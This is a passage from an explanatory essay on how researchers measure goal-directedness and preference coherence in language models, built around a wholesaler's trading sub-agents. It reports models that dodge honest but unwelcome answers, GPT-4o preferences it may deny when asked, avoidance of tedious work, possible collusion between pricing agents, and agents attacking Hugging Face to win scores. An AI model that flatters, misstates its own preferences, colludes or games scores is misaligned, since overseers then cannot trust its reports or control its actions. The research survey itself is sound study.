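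In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues propose finding agents by changing how the world responds to what they do. Suppose a mouse runs across ice towards some cheese. An ordinary causal model includes where the mouse runs and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add variables for the mechanisms behind these events, such as how slippery the ice is and what rule the mouse uses to choose its path. The mouse counts as an agent if it adopts a different rule to reach the cheese when the ice becomes more slippery. A stone sliding across the slipperier ice would also end up somewhere else, but it has no rule that adapts to the consequences.

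The wholesaler could apply the same idea by changing what a trade leads to. If the system values completed trades, it should lose interest in extra ones when the software stops recording them as complete. If it values money, the missing record shouldn't matter. (It may have to go through more training before it adapts.)

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, points out a weakness of the causal test. If the modeller includes the mechanism variables, the algorithm identifies the mouse as an agent, and if she leaves them out, it doesn't, although the two models describe essentially the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a measure of degree to a yes or a no. They ask how well a proposed aim predicts what the system does. If the aim gives action a an expected utility of U(a), it predicts that the system will choose a with a probability p(a) proportional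 to

e^(βU(a)),

where a higher β means that the system picks better actions more reliably. After choosing the β that predicts best, we compare the prediction with random guessing among the k possible actions. In bits, the score is

the average of log₂ p(a), plus log₂ k.

If the mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the aim of getting cheese scores about 0.28. It would score 1 if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if the mouse went each way half the time.

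The formula can also be applied to actions that come from more than one body. Suppose the wholesaler needs one order a day, and exactly one of two sub-agents places it, each on a random half of the days. An aim that concerns only one sub-agent's orders predicts whether it will order on a given day no better than a coin toss. But the aim that exactly one order be placed narrows the pair's four possible combinations of actions to two, and scores 1. By this measure, the pair has a purpose that neither member shows alone.

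The score still depends on which aims we try. If we allow aims as detailed as the utility functions over whole histories, we can always find one that predicts everything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, argues that looking for goals inside a model also has problems, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. That may be true of a single number for how much purpose a system has. But the wholesaler only needs to know whether one particular aim predicts the system's trades better than another, which is an easier question.

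Other researchers start from a goal they have given the model. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by testing the abilities on subtasks. For instance, if a model can take repeated measurements but takes only one when it needs an accurate estimate, the poor result isn't due to lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with an analysis of what the model's internal states represent. This could show whether an agent that took a bad route had a different goal or a wrong map.

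### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for aims that nobody had given the models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

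If a model answered at random, its preferences would form a cycle, like the academic's among the three jobs, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly.

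These tests compared options in pairs, so they would have missed the diner's kind of incoherence, which appears only when a third option is added to the menu. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but less impressive than the results for pairs.

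Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models get larger. This similarity doesn't show that large models are coming to share a purpose. If two models both rank "You receive a pet parrot" highly, each may favor getting the parrot for itself, like the two runners who both want to win.

A coherent ranking also need not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first replicated the earlier finding with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had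 ranked low. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An exhortation to try hard with no exhortation | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome with no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when exhorted to, and the judges could tell. Yet the models' own rankings made no detectable difference to their writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that a model will work for what it prefers. However, the models may not have believed in the sponsor. None of the seven was among the most capable models of its time, and stronger ones might behave differently.

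*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to do the tasks they picked. A model might choose between alphabetizing a short list and alphabetizing one twice as long, or between writing a few metaphors and writing more. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the work was tedious. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't like. As in the earlier study, the more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences.

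The models had fairly similar preferences about which questions to answer, with a typical correlation of 0.79. Their preferences about which kinds of professional work to take on were less similar, with correlations around 0.5 or 0.6 and almost no agreement between some pairs. So a system that combines different models may include different preferences about its work, even if its owner gives every model the same goal.

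Shared preferences can also cause agents to fail to coordinate. If two copies of a model working for a wholesaler both dislike counting stock, each may leave it to the other, and the wholesaler will run out of some goods. An outsider might mistake the effect of this shared preference for a difference in aims.

How the researchers elicit the preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. This is a reason to trust the wholesaler's trading records over the system's own account of why it traded.

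A system that wants only what its owner wants could still serve her incoherently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, from a description of the person's tastes. No single utility function fitted the answers well. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the finding that models have coherent preferences of their own. But if the wholesaler's sub-agents each work out separately what she would pay for storage, they may trade as if they worked for different people.

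### Three changes the wholesaler could make

Changing the system's design could help show why it lost 30, which these measurements don't, because the three explanations predict different responses. She could change who benefits from each trade, as the British government did with the child allowance, by scoring both sub-agents on the whole budget instead of on supplies and cash. She could let each sub-agent see the other's plans. Or she could replace the seller with a new copy that has the same instructions but the buyer's notes about demand.

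| Change | Clashing credences | Different aims | Misdescribed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score both sub-agents on the whole budget | The loss continues | The loss stops | The loss continues |
| Show each sub-agent the other's plans | The loss stops | The loss stops if they can strike a bargain | The loss continues |
| Replace the seller with a copy that has the buyer's notes | The loss stops | The loss continues | The loss continues |

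If the credences clash, a new score gives the sub-agents no reason to change, because both already want to protect the budget and each still thinks its own trade is good. But the new copy would have a credence of 0.75 and wouldn't sell for 40 a contract it thought was worth 75. If the aims differ, better notes about demand won't help, because the new copy would still have instructions to raise cash. But the buyer and seller could trade with each other at 55 once they knew each other's plans, and the dealer would make nothing.

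No single row separates all three explanations, but the first and third together do. The second row also matters because if the sub-agents wanted the same thing and only lacked each other's information, as the two doctors did, letting them communicate would both show this and fix the problem.

The first row is the hardest to interpret for a learned system. Zhou and Ackerman's models ignored the outcomes they were offered, so if a new score has no effect, the sub-agents may share an aim or may not care about scores. The wholesaler therefore needs a control, such as a score known to change what each sub-agent does when it works alone. The sub-agents also have to believe her, since agents act on what they think earns a score, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. If she uses the new score to train the sub-agents further, she may give them an aim they didn't have before, and the loss may stop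 without her learning why it began.

When agents' actions fit together suspiciously well, blocking their communication can help show why. Suppose two rival firms' pricing agents both keep their prices high, and a regulator stops them from exchanging messages. If prices fall, the agents were probably coordinating through the messages. If prices stay high, the agents may have learned to expect retaliation for undercutting, or they may be copies of one model that reach the same conclusion separately. To test the second explanation, the regulator could replace one of them with a different company's model. If prices then fall, the similarity between the copies probably kept them high, although the new model may just be worse at setting prices.
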